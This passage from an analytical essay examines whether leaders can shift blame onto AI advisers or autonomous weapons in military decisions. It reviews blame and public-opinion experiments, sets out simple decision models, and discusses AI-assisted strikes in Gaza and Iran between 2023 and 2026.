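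| Experiment | What the AI did | Who might be blamed | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | Advised | Judge | No reduction for following the advice |
| Zwald and colleagues | Acted, with more or less autonomy | Drone operator | Less blame as autonomy rose |
| Dawtry and Callan | Acted, with more or less sophistication | Operator and officer | No significant change for either |
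| Kneer and Christen | Acted in place of a human pilot | General | More responsibility than for sending a human |
| Meier and colleagues | Acted independently of a human | Human and machine | More blame for one meant less for the other |

Whether the AI advised or acted does not by itself explain these results. The AI acted in four of the five experiments, but blame clearly fell as autonomy increased in only one of those four. In Kneer and Christen's experiment, the responsibility attributed to the general rose.

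A narrower explanation fits better, which is that a machine reduces blame for the person whose task it takes over. An autonomous drone does some of the operator's job. In Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment, where delegating also brought some protection from blame, the algorithm did the whole task. But the officer with the sophisticated robot gave the same order as the officer with the simpler one, and the judge with an algorithm still had to pass sentence.

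On this account, an AI adviser would do little to shield a head of government from blame, because she still decides whether to attack. A machine that executes her order would shield the people who used to carry it out. She would reduce her own blame only by handing over the decision to attack, as she would under an automatic rule for retaliation. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, though, so it needs a separate test.

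A good test would give the same official an AI that advises in one version and acts in another, changing nothing else. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) comes fairly close. Its two surveys, of 200 people each, used stories about bail in which an AI either advised or decided. But the researchers compared AI advisers with human advisers, and AI decision-makers with human ones. People assigned more present and future responsibility to the humans and expected both humans and AI to justify their decisions. These comparisons are little help in working out whether a judge would be blamed less for taking an AI's advice or for handing it the decision.

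Several other differences between the experiments could explain why blame shifted in some and not in others, most obviously the type of official. Respondents may see a drone operator as a junior employee who uses the equipment he is given, but expect judges and generals to exercise judgement. These studies can't separate the effect of rank from that of the AI's role, because the only official who took advice was a judge and the person whose blame fell was the most junior.

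The stories also describe very different offences. The judge was too lenient with a drunk driver, the drone operator was involved in a mistake, and the pilot deliberately killed soldiers who were surrendering. People who forgive an accident may insist on holding someone responsible for a war crime.

Wording also affects the results. Kneer and Christen asked about moral responsibility, whereas Zwald and colleagues asked about blame, and a person can think that a general bears responsibility without wanting to punish him. Dawtry and Callan showed that the two words "autonomous robot" are enough to change the answers. The comparison respondents make may matter even more. Zwald and colleagues compared machines with different degrees of autonomy, Kneer and Christen compared a machine with a human pilot, and Feier and colleagues compared an algorithm with doing the task oneself. An AI could easily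 look like a good scapegoat compared with doing the task oneself but a poor one compared with a human pilot.

### Which uses people accept

If people blame whoever breaks a norm, they may blame a leader for using AI in a way they consider wrong, even if the machine made the fatal mistake. Knowing which uses they accept is therefore useful, although people who support a weapon beforehand may not be lenient after it kills the wrong people.

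In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when the weapons were more useful than the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf and colleagues asked whether worries about responsibility also affect support. They told 999 Americans about a United Nations-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could strike a suspected training camp with either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous drone that chose its own target.

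Without further information, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. A separate survey of 300 people suggests one reason, which is that respondents on average put the risk of misidentifying the target at 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. When the researchers stated that the two drones carried equal risk, the odds of preferring the autonomous one doubled. When they described the autonomous drone as modestly safer, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies that about six in ten people preferred it. Describing it as much safer did not raise the odds significantly further.

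Some participants also read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought legal accountability would be harder to assign for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55 per cent thought the same about moral responsibility. Those who held these views were no less likely than others to support using the drone.

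A government may thus win support fairly easily for a weapon that makes blame harder to assign, as long as people believe it is accurate. Rosendorf and colleagues caution that responsibility may still matter to people, since one sentence about accountable officers might not have been enough to reassure them. People may also care about it much more once there are victims. Participants in the experiment chose which drone to use and were not asked whom to punish after a failure.

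Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and two colleagues later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This helps in thinking about interstate crises, because much of the earlier research had used terrorists as the target.

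*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most extensive recent evidence on opinion. In January 2026, the researchers surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to running an automatic defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

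In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and supported the automatic defence system least. Using AI to identify targets for future air strikes had more support, even though it also helps to kill people. Even so, average support for the automatic system fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The wording may have raised support by presenting the system as defensive, since people might object more to one that attacks first.

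A general belief that AI benefits society predicted support for military AI better than anything else the researchers measured. Each extra point on the scale of perceived benefits went with 0.45 points more support. People who accepted military force more readily were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses overall, but it predicted opposition to the automatic system.

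Americans seem to have similar worries. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults for the technology think tank ITIF (2026), 54 per cent were very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. Concern was higher among Democrats (63 per cent) than Republicans (49 per cent), so the political risk of using such weapons may depend on whose votes a leader needs.

These results suggest a problem for leaders who might prefer an autonomous weapon to an AI adviser because the weapon leaves fewer human decisions to criticise. People least like the uses that leave the least to humans, so a leader may have a better excuse when the weapon makes a mistake but more trouble defending her choice to use it. Choosing an adviser is easier to defend, but it leaves her with the decision. Jungherr and colleagues' survey doesn't show which effect is stronger, because it measured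 support, not blame. None of the six uses it covered involved an AI that predicts an attack or advises a government to go to war.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how much the public blames a national leader who followed or overrode an AI's assessment in a crisis. Existing experiments each cover part of the question. Ozer and colleagues compared following an AI with overriding it, but the decision-maker was a judge. Kneer and Christen studied a military commander, but he had sent an AI to act rather than asked for its advice. Miller and Reeves studied elected executives after crises, but no AI was involved. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, a paper on the programme of an April 2026 conference, examines how a sense of threat affects Americans' views on moral responsibility for civilian casualties in AI-enabled warfare, but it does not centre on a leader's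 choice to accept or reject advice.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to design. Respondents could read one of ten versions of a story about a prime minister who must decide whether to strike a neighbour that may be about to attack. In half of the versions, she strikes when no attack was coming, and in the other half, she waits and the neighbour attacks. Within each half, the versions would differ in whether she decided without an adviser, followed or overrode an AI, or followed or overrode her intelligence chief.

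Comparing the leader who followed the AI with the one who had no adviser would show whether the AI protects her from blame. Comparing her with the leader who followed the intelligence chief would show whether an AI shields her more or less than a person does. The versions in which she overrode the AI would show whether she has reason to fear ignoring it, and whether she has more reason to fear ignoring a warning of an attack than advice to wait. If people punish leaders much more for ignoring warnings than for acting on false alarms, a leader could have good reason to follow a warning that she doubts.

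Respondents should rate the leader, the AI, its developer and the officials on separate scales, so that blaming one does not force them to excuse another. They should also say whether they would vote for the leader, because more blame does not always mean fewer votes. About 150 people per version, or 1,500 in all, would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Dawtry and Callan found for their robot. Detecting a difference as small as the one they found for its operator would take about 16,000.

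Even in this experiment, respondents would learn as fact what the AI had predicted and what the leader did about it, which voters may never learn so clearly after a real strike. Another version could present the AI's role as the leader's own claim and have a rival dispute it.

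## How the blame motive changes when and how far leaders delegate

Until someone runs that experiment, nobody can say how much blame a leader should expect for following an AI adviser or for overriding it. A simple model with invented numbers can still show how her expectations would affect her decisions.

Suppose the AI recommends one of two actions, such as striking or waiting, and one of them must turn out to be a mistake. The leader thinks the AI is wrong with probability p. A mistake makes her worse off by H because she cares about the harm itself. Blame for the mistake makes her worse off by a further F if she followed the AI, or O if she overrode it.

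If she follows the AI, she pays only when it is wrong, so her expected cost is p × (H + F). If she overrides it, she pays only when it was right, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × (H + O). She therefore follows the AI when

p < (H + O) / (2H + F + O).

| Harm (H) | Blame after following (F) | Blame after overriding (O) | She follows if she thinks the chance that the AI is wrong is below |
|---|---|---|---|
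| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 60% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 40% |
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 51% |

Suppose a wrong decision causes 10 units of harm, and a leader expects 2 units of blame if she was wrong to follow the AI and 8 if she was wrong to override it. She thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the AI is wrong. Her expected harm and blame total 0.55 × (10 + 2) = 6.6 if she follows the AI and 0.45 × (10 + 8) = 8.1 if she overrides it, so she follows advice that she thinks is probably mistaken. If she cared only about the harm, she would compare 5.5 with 4.5 and override the AI.

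If a leader expects the same amount of blame either way, even severe blame does not distort her choice, and the threshold stays at 50 per cent. This is why some proposed norms try to equalise F and O. Blame also matters less to a leader who cares a great deal about the harm. In the last row of the table, a tenfold increase in that concern lowers the threshold from 60 per cent to 51.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a more general model of this kind. Its decision-maker suffers an extra personal loss when she goes against the algorithm's recommendation and is wrong, as a judge might if she mistakenly released a defendant whom the algorithm recommended jailing. She therefore follows the algorithm too often and neglects information that only she has, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. A head of government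 might similarly disregard her own impression from a phone call with the neighbouring country's president.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two changes to the algorithm. It could make the recommendation that people are afraid to override less frequent, or it could give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation gives the judge less information, but it lets her use what she knows without fear of contradicting a machine. A ministry that wants protection from blame would have little reason to buy a system that does this, because it would give no recommendation in the cases where the ministry most wanted that protection.

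Whether people expect more blame for overriding an AI probably depends on who will judge them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. According to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the American evidence suggests that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. Legal scholars, by contrast, had argued that accepting unusual advice would expose doctors to more liability.

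For doctors, O seems to be larger than F. For the judge in the drunk-driving story, the two were about equal, although Albright's results suggest that real judges act as if overriding were more dangerous. A head of government may be in either position and may not know which.

### Choosing the second-best option on purpose

The model assumes that officials will make defensive decisions, choosing an option they think is worse. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C.Y.A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component.

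The managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions each. Eighty per cent admitted to at least one, and 17 per cent said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. The true figures may be higher, because people tend to under-report such behaviour and superiors who feared the results may not have passed the survey on to their staff.

Artinger and colleagues describe a manager who kept a senior colleague on a team, despite expecting serious damage, because moving him would have caused a quarrel. Another manager hired a weaker internal candidate under pressure from above. Others hire consultants after they have already decided, to have a scapegoat if the plan fails. An AI adviser could also serve as a scapegoat, and would probably cost less than a consultant.

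Not all of the managers' examples were blame avoidance in the political sense. About 35 per cent concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19 per cent concerned giving in to superiors. But managers reported more defensive decisions when their teams reacted to failure by looking for a culprit instead of a cause. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.3, and both measures came from the same questionnaire, so it cannot show that looking for a culprit caused the defensive decisions.

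A later experiment provides better evidence of cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. The managers made more defensive decisions when it was unsafe to admit mistakes in the imagined team and its leader also lacked authenticity. An authentic leader made up for an unsafe team. The researchers' first estimate was that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8 per cent of its annual revenue in missed opportunities.

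One result from the German administration fits the theory poorly. About a third of the managers said that elected local politicians directly influenced their work, but they reported no more defensive decisions than the other managers. Managers mentioned politics more often when explaining why defensive decisions happen than when giving examples of their own. Artinger and colleagues suspect that some were using politicians as a scapegoat for their defensive decisions. The survey also included no elected politicians, whose position differs from that of the managers who work under them because they have to win elections.

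### Handing over the whole decision

A leader considering whether to delegate a decision outright compares her own mistakes with the system's, rather than comparing following its advice with overriding it. Suppose she errs 20 per cent of the time, and each mistake brings her 10 units of harm and 10 of blame. Her expected loss from deciding herself is 0.20 × 20 = 4. If a mistake by the system does the same harm but brings her only 4 units of blame, her expected loss from delegating is q × 14, where q is the system's error rate. She will delegate as long as q is below 4/14, or about 29 per cent, and so accept up to about nine more mistakes per hundred decisions than she would make herself.

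If people think she should not have left such a decision to a machine, each mistake the system makes might instead bring her 15 units of blame. Her expected loss from delegating is then q × 25, and she will use the system only if it errs less than 16 per cent of the time. She would refuse one that errs 18 per cent of the time, even though it is more accurate than she is.

The experiments give some support to each case. People in the logic-puzzle experiment were more lenient towards those who delegated to an algorithm, but General Smith was held more responsible for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human one. The same leader could therefore be too eager to delegate one kind of decision and too reluctant to delegate another.

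Credit for success can also change her choice. Suppose the system errs 20 per cent of the time, as she does, and a delegated mistake brings 4 units of blame. If success brings no credit, she prefers to delegate, because her expected loss is 2.8 if she delegates and 4 if she decides. If success brings 5 units of credit when she decides and 1 when the system does, her expected loss is 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0 for deciding and 2.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 2 for delegating, so she keeps the decision.

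She would therefore delegate decisions that people notice only when they go wrong. Sorting thousands of alerts about possible terrorists is one example, since nobody thanks a minister for correctly dismissing an alert. She would decide for herself whether to attempt a hostage rescue, even if the system estimated the odds as well as she did.

The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from the Zurich game and its later online version, where the threat of punishment encouraged people to delegate, and delegating reduced the credit they got for a fair choice. In the puzzle experiment, however, people who delegated to an algorithm lost no credit for right answers. If voters give credit the same way, leaders have less reason to keep the decisions that bring it.

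Military commanders may have more to lose from delegating. Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that an authorised AI adviser would relieve a commander of praise as well as blame. Militaries have celebrated commanders such as Napoleon and Nelson for centuries, and he expects a profound upheaval if planning a victory no longer brings much glory. An ambitious general might accept an AI for supply and surveillance but resist one that plans the main attack.

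### Refusing a system that would help

Officials can also protect themselves by doing nothing. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis use the title phrase for cases where officials who fear personal losses avoid decisions that would serve the public. A defence minister does this if she turns down an accurate warning system because she would have to answer for its first mistake.

Simpson's chapter helps to explain why fear of blame could lead commanders to reject an AI's advice when it is most useful. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts watching thought was a mistake. The program had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and later commentary treated it as the move that won the game. A military AI might likewise recommend sending tanks into a town where standard tactics call for infantry. If the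 commander refuses and loses, she can defend herself by citing accepted military practice, whereas if she agrees and loses, she has to explain why she ignored it.

In the model, surprising advice has a high F and a low O. A commander facing those values would follow the AI mainly when it recommended what she would have done anyway, so her army would gain little from it.

Simpson argues that once an institution has tested and authorised a system, the institution is responsible for the system's reliability, and a commander who uses it as instructed should not be blamed for following it. He may be right about what is fair, but the public may judge the commander differently. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, respondents tended to see following an algorithm as an abdication of duty.

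Some experimental evidence also suggests that people avoid AI to protect their reputations. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments by David Almog. In one, concern about their image led people to disregard AI recommendations even though other people's opinions did not affect their pay. In the other, workers used an AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. A leader whose reliance on AI will become public may have a similar reason to reject good advice from it.

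### Opaque systems and junior approvers

A leader who wants to avoid blame may care about how much outsiders can learn from a system. Suppose one system errs 20 per cent of the time and shows its reasoning, while another errs 25 per cent of the time and does not. After a failure, critics can search the first system's reasoning for a warning sign that the leader missed, so she expects 8 units of blame for a failure with the first system and only 3 with the second. If harm is again 10, her expected loss is 0.20 × (10 + 8) = 3.6 with the first system and 0.25 × (10 + 3) = 3.25 with the second. She therefore chooses the second, even though it makes five more mistakes in every hundred decisions.

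Simpson's account of responsibility makes this worry plausible. The commander in his example cannot examine the reasons for a surprising recommendation and knows only how reliable the system is in general, so it is unclear how far anyone could hold her responsible for trusting it. But the system's opacity could also increase F, because critics may ask why she killed people on advice that nobody could explain.

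There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Participants in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues requested more cheating when they could be vague about it, but they were no more likely to delegate. They were also choosing how to give instructions, which is a different decision from whether to buy a machine whose reasoning is hidden.

Leaders can protect themselves from blame even when a human must approve the AI's recommendations, by giving that job to someone else. Simpson imagines a ship's defence system that must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds while a sailor holds down a button to authorise it. The sailor formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them. If the system hits the wrong target, the navy can blame the sailor and avoid responsibility as an institution, which Simpson calls exploitative.

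*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the mock-jury study by Nguyen and colleagues, relates its findings to Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". The term describes how the person nearest to an automated system can absorb too much of the responsibility for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that AI makes this worse, since people held an employee more responsible for a mistake when the employee's partner was a machine.

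The superior can still be blamed. Participants in Dawtry and Callan's robot experiment blamed the commanding officer slightly more than the operator. But the officer had ordered the raid, and a minister who had only set up the approval procedure might find it easier to blame the person who pressed the button.

Moving approval down the ranks could also change the decisions. A lieutenant who wrongly overrides the AI may lose his career, while one who follows it has obeyed the procedure. If he expects 2 units of blame for wrongly following the AI and 8 for wrongly overriding it, he will approve recommendations that he thinks have a 59 per cent chance of being wrong. A general who expects equal blame for either mistake would reject them. In the German survey, managers at every level reported roughly the same number of defensive decisions, so it provides no evidence that junior people are more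 defensive in general. However, all of those managers supervised staff, and none was approving targets.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

So far both mistakes have done the same harm and brought blame that depended only on what the AI had advised. A leader who fears an invasion may expect much more blame for failing to stop a real attack than for striking when none was coming. If a is the chance of an attack, she strikes when

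a > S / (S + M),

where S is the total cost to her of a mistaken strike, and M is the total cost of a missed attack.

Suppose that each mistake does 10 units of harm, and that she expects 5 units of blame for a mistaken strike and 20 for a missed attack. Then S is 15 and M is 30, so she strikes if she thinks the chance of an attack is above a third. Without the blame, she would strike only if the chance was above a half. Blame can therefore lead her to attack a neighbour that she thinks probably won't attack her.

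An AI adviser again changes how much blame the leader would face. If it has warned of an attack and she ignores it, blame for missing the attack might rise from 20 to 30. If it has forecast no attack, she can cite the forecast if one comes, so blame for missing it might fall to 10, but blame for a mistaken strike might rise from 5 to 15.

| What the AI forecast | Cost of a mistaken strike | Cost of a missed attack | She strikes if the chance of attack is above |
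|---|---|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| An attack | 15 | 40 | 27% |
| No attack | 25 | 20 | 56% |

An AI could therefore restrain a nervous leader or push her towards war, depending on its forecast. But the officials who build and buy the system may also fear a missed attack more than a false alarm, and set it to warn early. It will then issue more warnings, each of which makes the leader more ready to strike. McLaughlin and Spiess's remedy would be to have the system issue fewer of the warnings that she is afraid to override.

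Striking first can be a defensive decision in this sense, even though it is dangerous. Artinger and colleagues distinguish defensive decisions from cautious ones, and give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis. A fund manager who thought an asset was overpriced might still buy it because everyone else was buying. This exposed the firm to a large loss, but the manager would not be the only one who was wrong.

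It is uncertain whether voters blame leaders more for missed attacks than for mistaken strikes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. Waiting is a form of inaction, so this tendency would favour restraint. But the victims of a missed attack are the leader's own citizens, while most victims of a mistaken strike cannot vote against her. This second consideration seems likely to matter more when the attack kills many people, but that is a guess.

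Professional tennis offers better evidence that officials trade one kind of mistake for another. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, check it in front of the crowd. Reversing a mistaken "in" call during a rally settles who won the point. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and that decision can start another argument.

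Almog and colleagues compared officials' original calls in 698 men's matches played with and without this review. With review, officials called close balls in more often. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 percentage points lower. After a public reversal, officials also tended not to repeat that type of mistake later in the match.

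Their overall accuracy did not get detectably worse, so anyone who counted only total mistakes would have missed the change. A government that judged its warning system by total errors could miss a similar change. A system that made fewer mistakes might still be more dangerous if more of them were mistaken strikes.

Tennis is only loosely comparable to war. The tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye review at random, and the officials risked a public argument rather than losing office. Hawk-Eye also checked their decisions afterwards instead of advising them beforehand. The officials shifted towards calls that let play continue, whereas a leader who fears a missed attack would shift towards intervening.

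### Trust or self-protection

A leader with automation bias underestimates p, the chance that the AI is wrong. A leader who wants to avoid blame may estimate p correctly but follow the AI at a higher p than she otherwise would. Suppose the AI has a 55 per cent chance of being wrong. One leader thinks the chance is 30 per cent and follows the AI out of misplaced trust. Another knows that it is 55 per cent but follows the AI because, to avoid blame, she accepts a chance of error of up to 60 per cent. Telling them the true figure would change only the first leader's decision.

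Kahn and colleagues tested future officers for automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had a few seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

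| Response to the AI in the easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

The cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to switch to a wrong answer because of the AI. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told it was thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference between cadets and civilians, although the experiment could not establish this. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, but a separate analysis that allowed for this still favoured them.

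Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept the identification.

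An Australian experiment also found little deference to AI. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets watch short films and decide whether to fire a remote weapon at a stranger (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some films had labels, apparently from an AI, that identified objects correctly or incorrectly. The labels did not significantly affect whether the cadets made the right decision. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the stranger for themselves, whereas a minister reading an attack forecast cannot see the predicted attack.

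Dobos and colleagues list automation bias and "moral buffering" as separate reasons why soldiers might rely on AI too much. In moral buffering, a person leaves a decision to a machine to avoid guilt or shame if it goes badly. This is closer to the blame motive, but it protects a person's conscience more than her career. A leader might delegate for this reason even if she knew nobody would find out what she had done.

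Neither group of cadets had to answer to anyone for a mistake. The West Point volunteers received a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey, whatever they decided. In the model's terms, F and O were both close to zero. The experiments are therefore useful for measuring trust in AI, but they cannot show how the cadets would behave if they might later have to explain to an inquiry why they had ignored the AI.

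If officers with this training later follow bad advice much more often in the field, automation bias will be a less convincing explanation and fear of blame a more plausible one. Orders could also explain it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require soldiers to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, in which case senior officers would be at fault. A senior officer might write such a procedure because he trusts the system too much, or to give everyone under him the same excuse.

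More experienced officers may have thought harder about blame. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in military AI in nine scenarios that randomly varied its purpose, precision, autonomy, oversight and results. On a scale from 0 to 1, full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with shared human control, and the highest number of civilian deaths reduced it by 0.31. International regulation increased trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation.

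Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted it more, although the statistical evidence was weak. Lushenko suggests that such approval may help protect commanders from blame, and that international rules may spread accountability for civilian deaths. This would fit the blame motive well, but he did not measure whether officers wanted that protection. They may simply have thought that a system was safer or more lawful if someone outside the army had checked it. One officer said that international oversight was important for ensuring that the United States obeyed international law.

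Another officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from "strike systems without a human to hold accountable". The remark suggests that the officer was concerned that somebody should answer for mistakes, which is different from wanting to escape blame.

Trust is also a poor measure of defensive reliance, because an officer who follows an AI for protection from blame may not trust it at all, and would give it a low rating in a survey like Lushenko's. The survey's scenarios described a new technology that the army used in a large war, not a system advising a president on whether to start one. Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from the battlefield to strategy, but he leaves this for later studies to test.

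None of these participants was a political leader. Officers depend on their superiors for promotion and can face military justice, while a head of government depends on voters and her party, and can dismiss her advisers. She may have had no AI training beyond a briefing. She can also influence which system her government buys and who has to approve its recommendations, whereas the cadets only received advice. Low automation bias in a cadet is therefore weak evidence of low automation bias in a head of government, and it doesn't measure how much she fears blame.

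A version of the West Point experiment could at least separate fear of blame from trust in the AI. Researchers could tell half of the participants that a panel would see the AI's recommendation and question them about any mistake. Before deciding, all participants would estimate how likely the AI was to be wrong. If those who expected questions followed the AI more often than others who gave the same estimate, fear of blame would explain the difference better than trust. Sitting heads of government are unlikely to volunteer, but former ministers and members of defence committees might.

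## Who was blamed after AI-assisted strikes in Gaza and Iran, 2023 to 2026

Heads of government are unlikely to take the West Point test, but officials in two recent wars have had to explain strikes that killed civilians after their forces used AI to help choose targets. These cases concern what to hit during a war, not whether to start one. They also lack a control group, and the evidence is limited by secrecy, denials and the use of anonymous sources.

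### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Guardian reported, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, quotes a United Nations expert's report that names two more systems, Gospel and Where's Daddy?, which also helped produce target lists.

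The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently before an attack.

Radeljić argues that AI lets states deflect blame onto algorithmic "errors" and present civilian deaths as the result of a miscalculation. In its reply, the Israeli military instead insisted that analysts checked every target, which made it harder to say later that a machine had picked the wrong person. After its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers on 1 April 2024, the military admitted a serious mistake and blamed misidentification and breaches of procedure. It dismissed two officers, reprimanded several commanders and did not mention an algorithm.

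Radeljić also claims that when designers, data engineers, military controllers and politicians all have a part in a killing, perhaps none of them is fully responsible, and officials can escape blame without mentioning the software. Something like this may have happened in Gaza. But this claim is harder to test, because large organisations have always spread responsibility, and only a comparison with strikes planned without AI could show that AI made the problem worse.

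One of the officers told the Guardian that "the machine did it coldly" and that this made it easier. The remark is about easing the officer's own conscience, which Dobos and colleagues would call moral buffering. It is little evidence of whether the officer feared an inquiry.

### The president blames Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while parents were arriving to collect their children. Counts of the dead differ. According to a reconstruction by AP (2026), the monitoring group Airwars identified 157 victims, including 123 children, and put the full toll at between 157 and 168. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, gives at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian officials cited by The New York Times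 (2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

On 7 March, a week after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that Iran blamed the United States and Israel, that neither had claimed responsibility, and that an Israeli military spokesperson knew of no Israeli strikes in the area.

That day President Donald Trump told reporters on his plane that "it was done by Iran" and that Iranian munitions had no accuracy. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, stood beside him. Hegseth and other officials said only that the strike was under investigation, according to the New York Times.

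A video that appeared on 8 March showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school. Of the countries fighting the war, only the United States uses Tomahawks. The next day Trump wrongly suggested that Iran might have some too. When a reporter asked why he was the only person in his administration blaming Iran, he said he didn't know enough about it and would accept the result of the inquiry.

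On 10 March, Hegseth accused Iran of firing missiles from schools and hospitals, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). He did not say that anyone had fired from the school on the list. When the Post asked about the claim, his office referred the newspaper back to the same remarks.

In Weaver's terms, the president had found a scapegoat. An enemy is a convenient scapegoat in wartime because few voters will take its side, but anyone with the video could check the facts behind this accusation. Trump was vaguer in late June, when he told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report, that missiles had been "flying all over the place" and that he didn't think it was "us", AP reported. He did not mention AI in any of these remarks.

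### Critics blame the machine

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says critics rushed to blame AI for the deaths at the school. They already knew from press reports that US forces had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon and Anthropic were also arguing in public over the company's limits on military use. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes on Iran, and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime.

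Their suspicion was reasonable, because the military had used AI heavily. Its main system was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can select a target and then choose the weapons by clicking on a screen. A Pentagon official called this "revolutionary". Claude has been part of the system since late 2024.

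Maven served as an AI adviser in the Iran war. Before the war began, it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to people who spoke to The Washington Post. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is about one every 86 seconds, although planners had chosen many of them long before.

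### Officials blame the data

On 11 March the New York Times reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, opened three public entrances, painted play areas on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the military develop targets, still listed the building as a military site. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used the agency's old data to set the coordinates for the strike.

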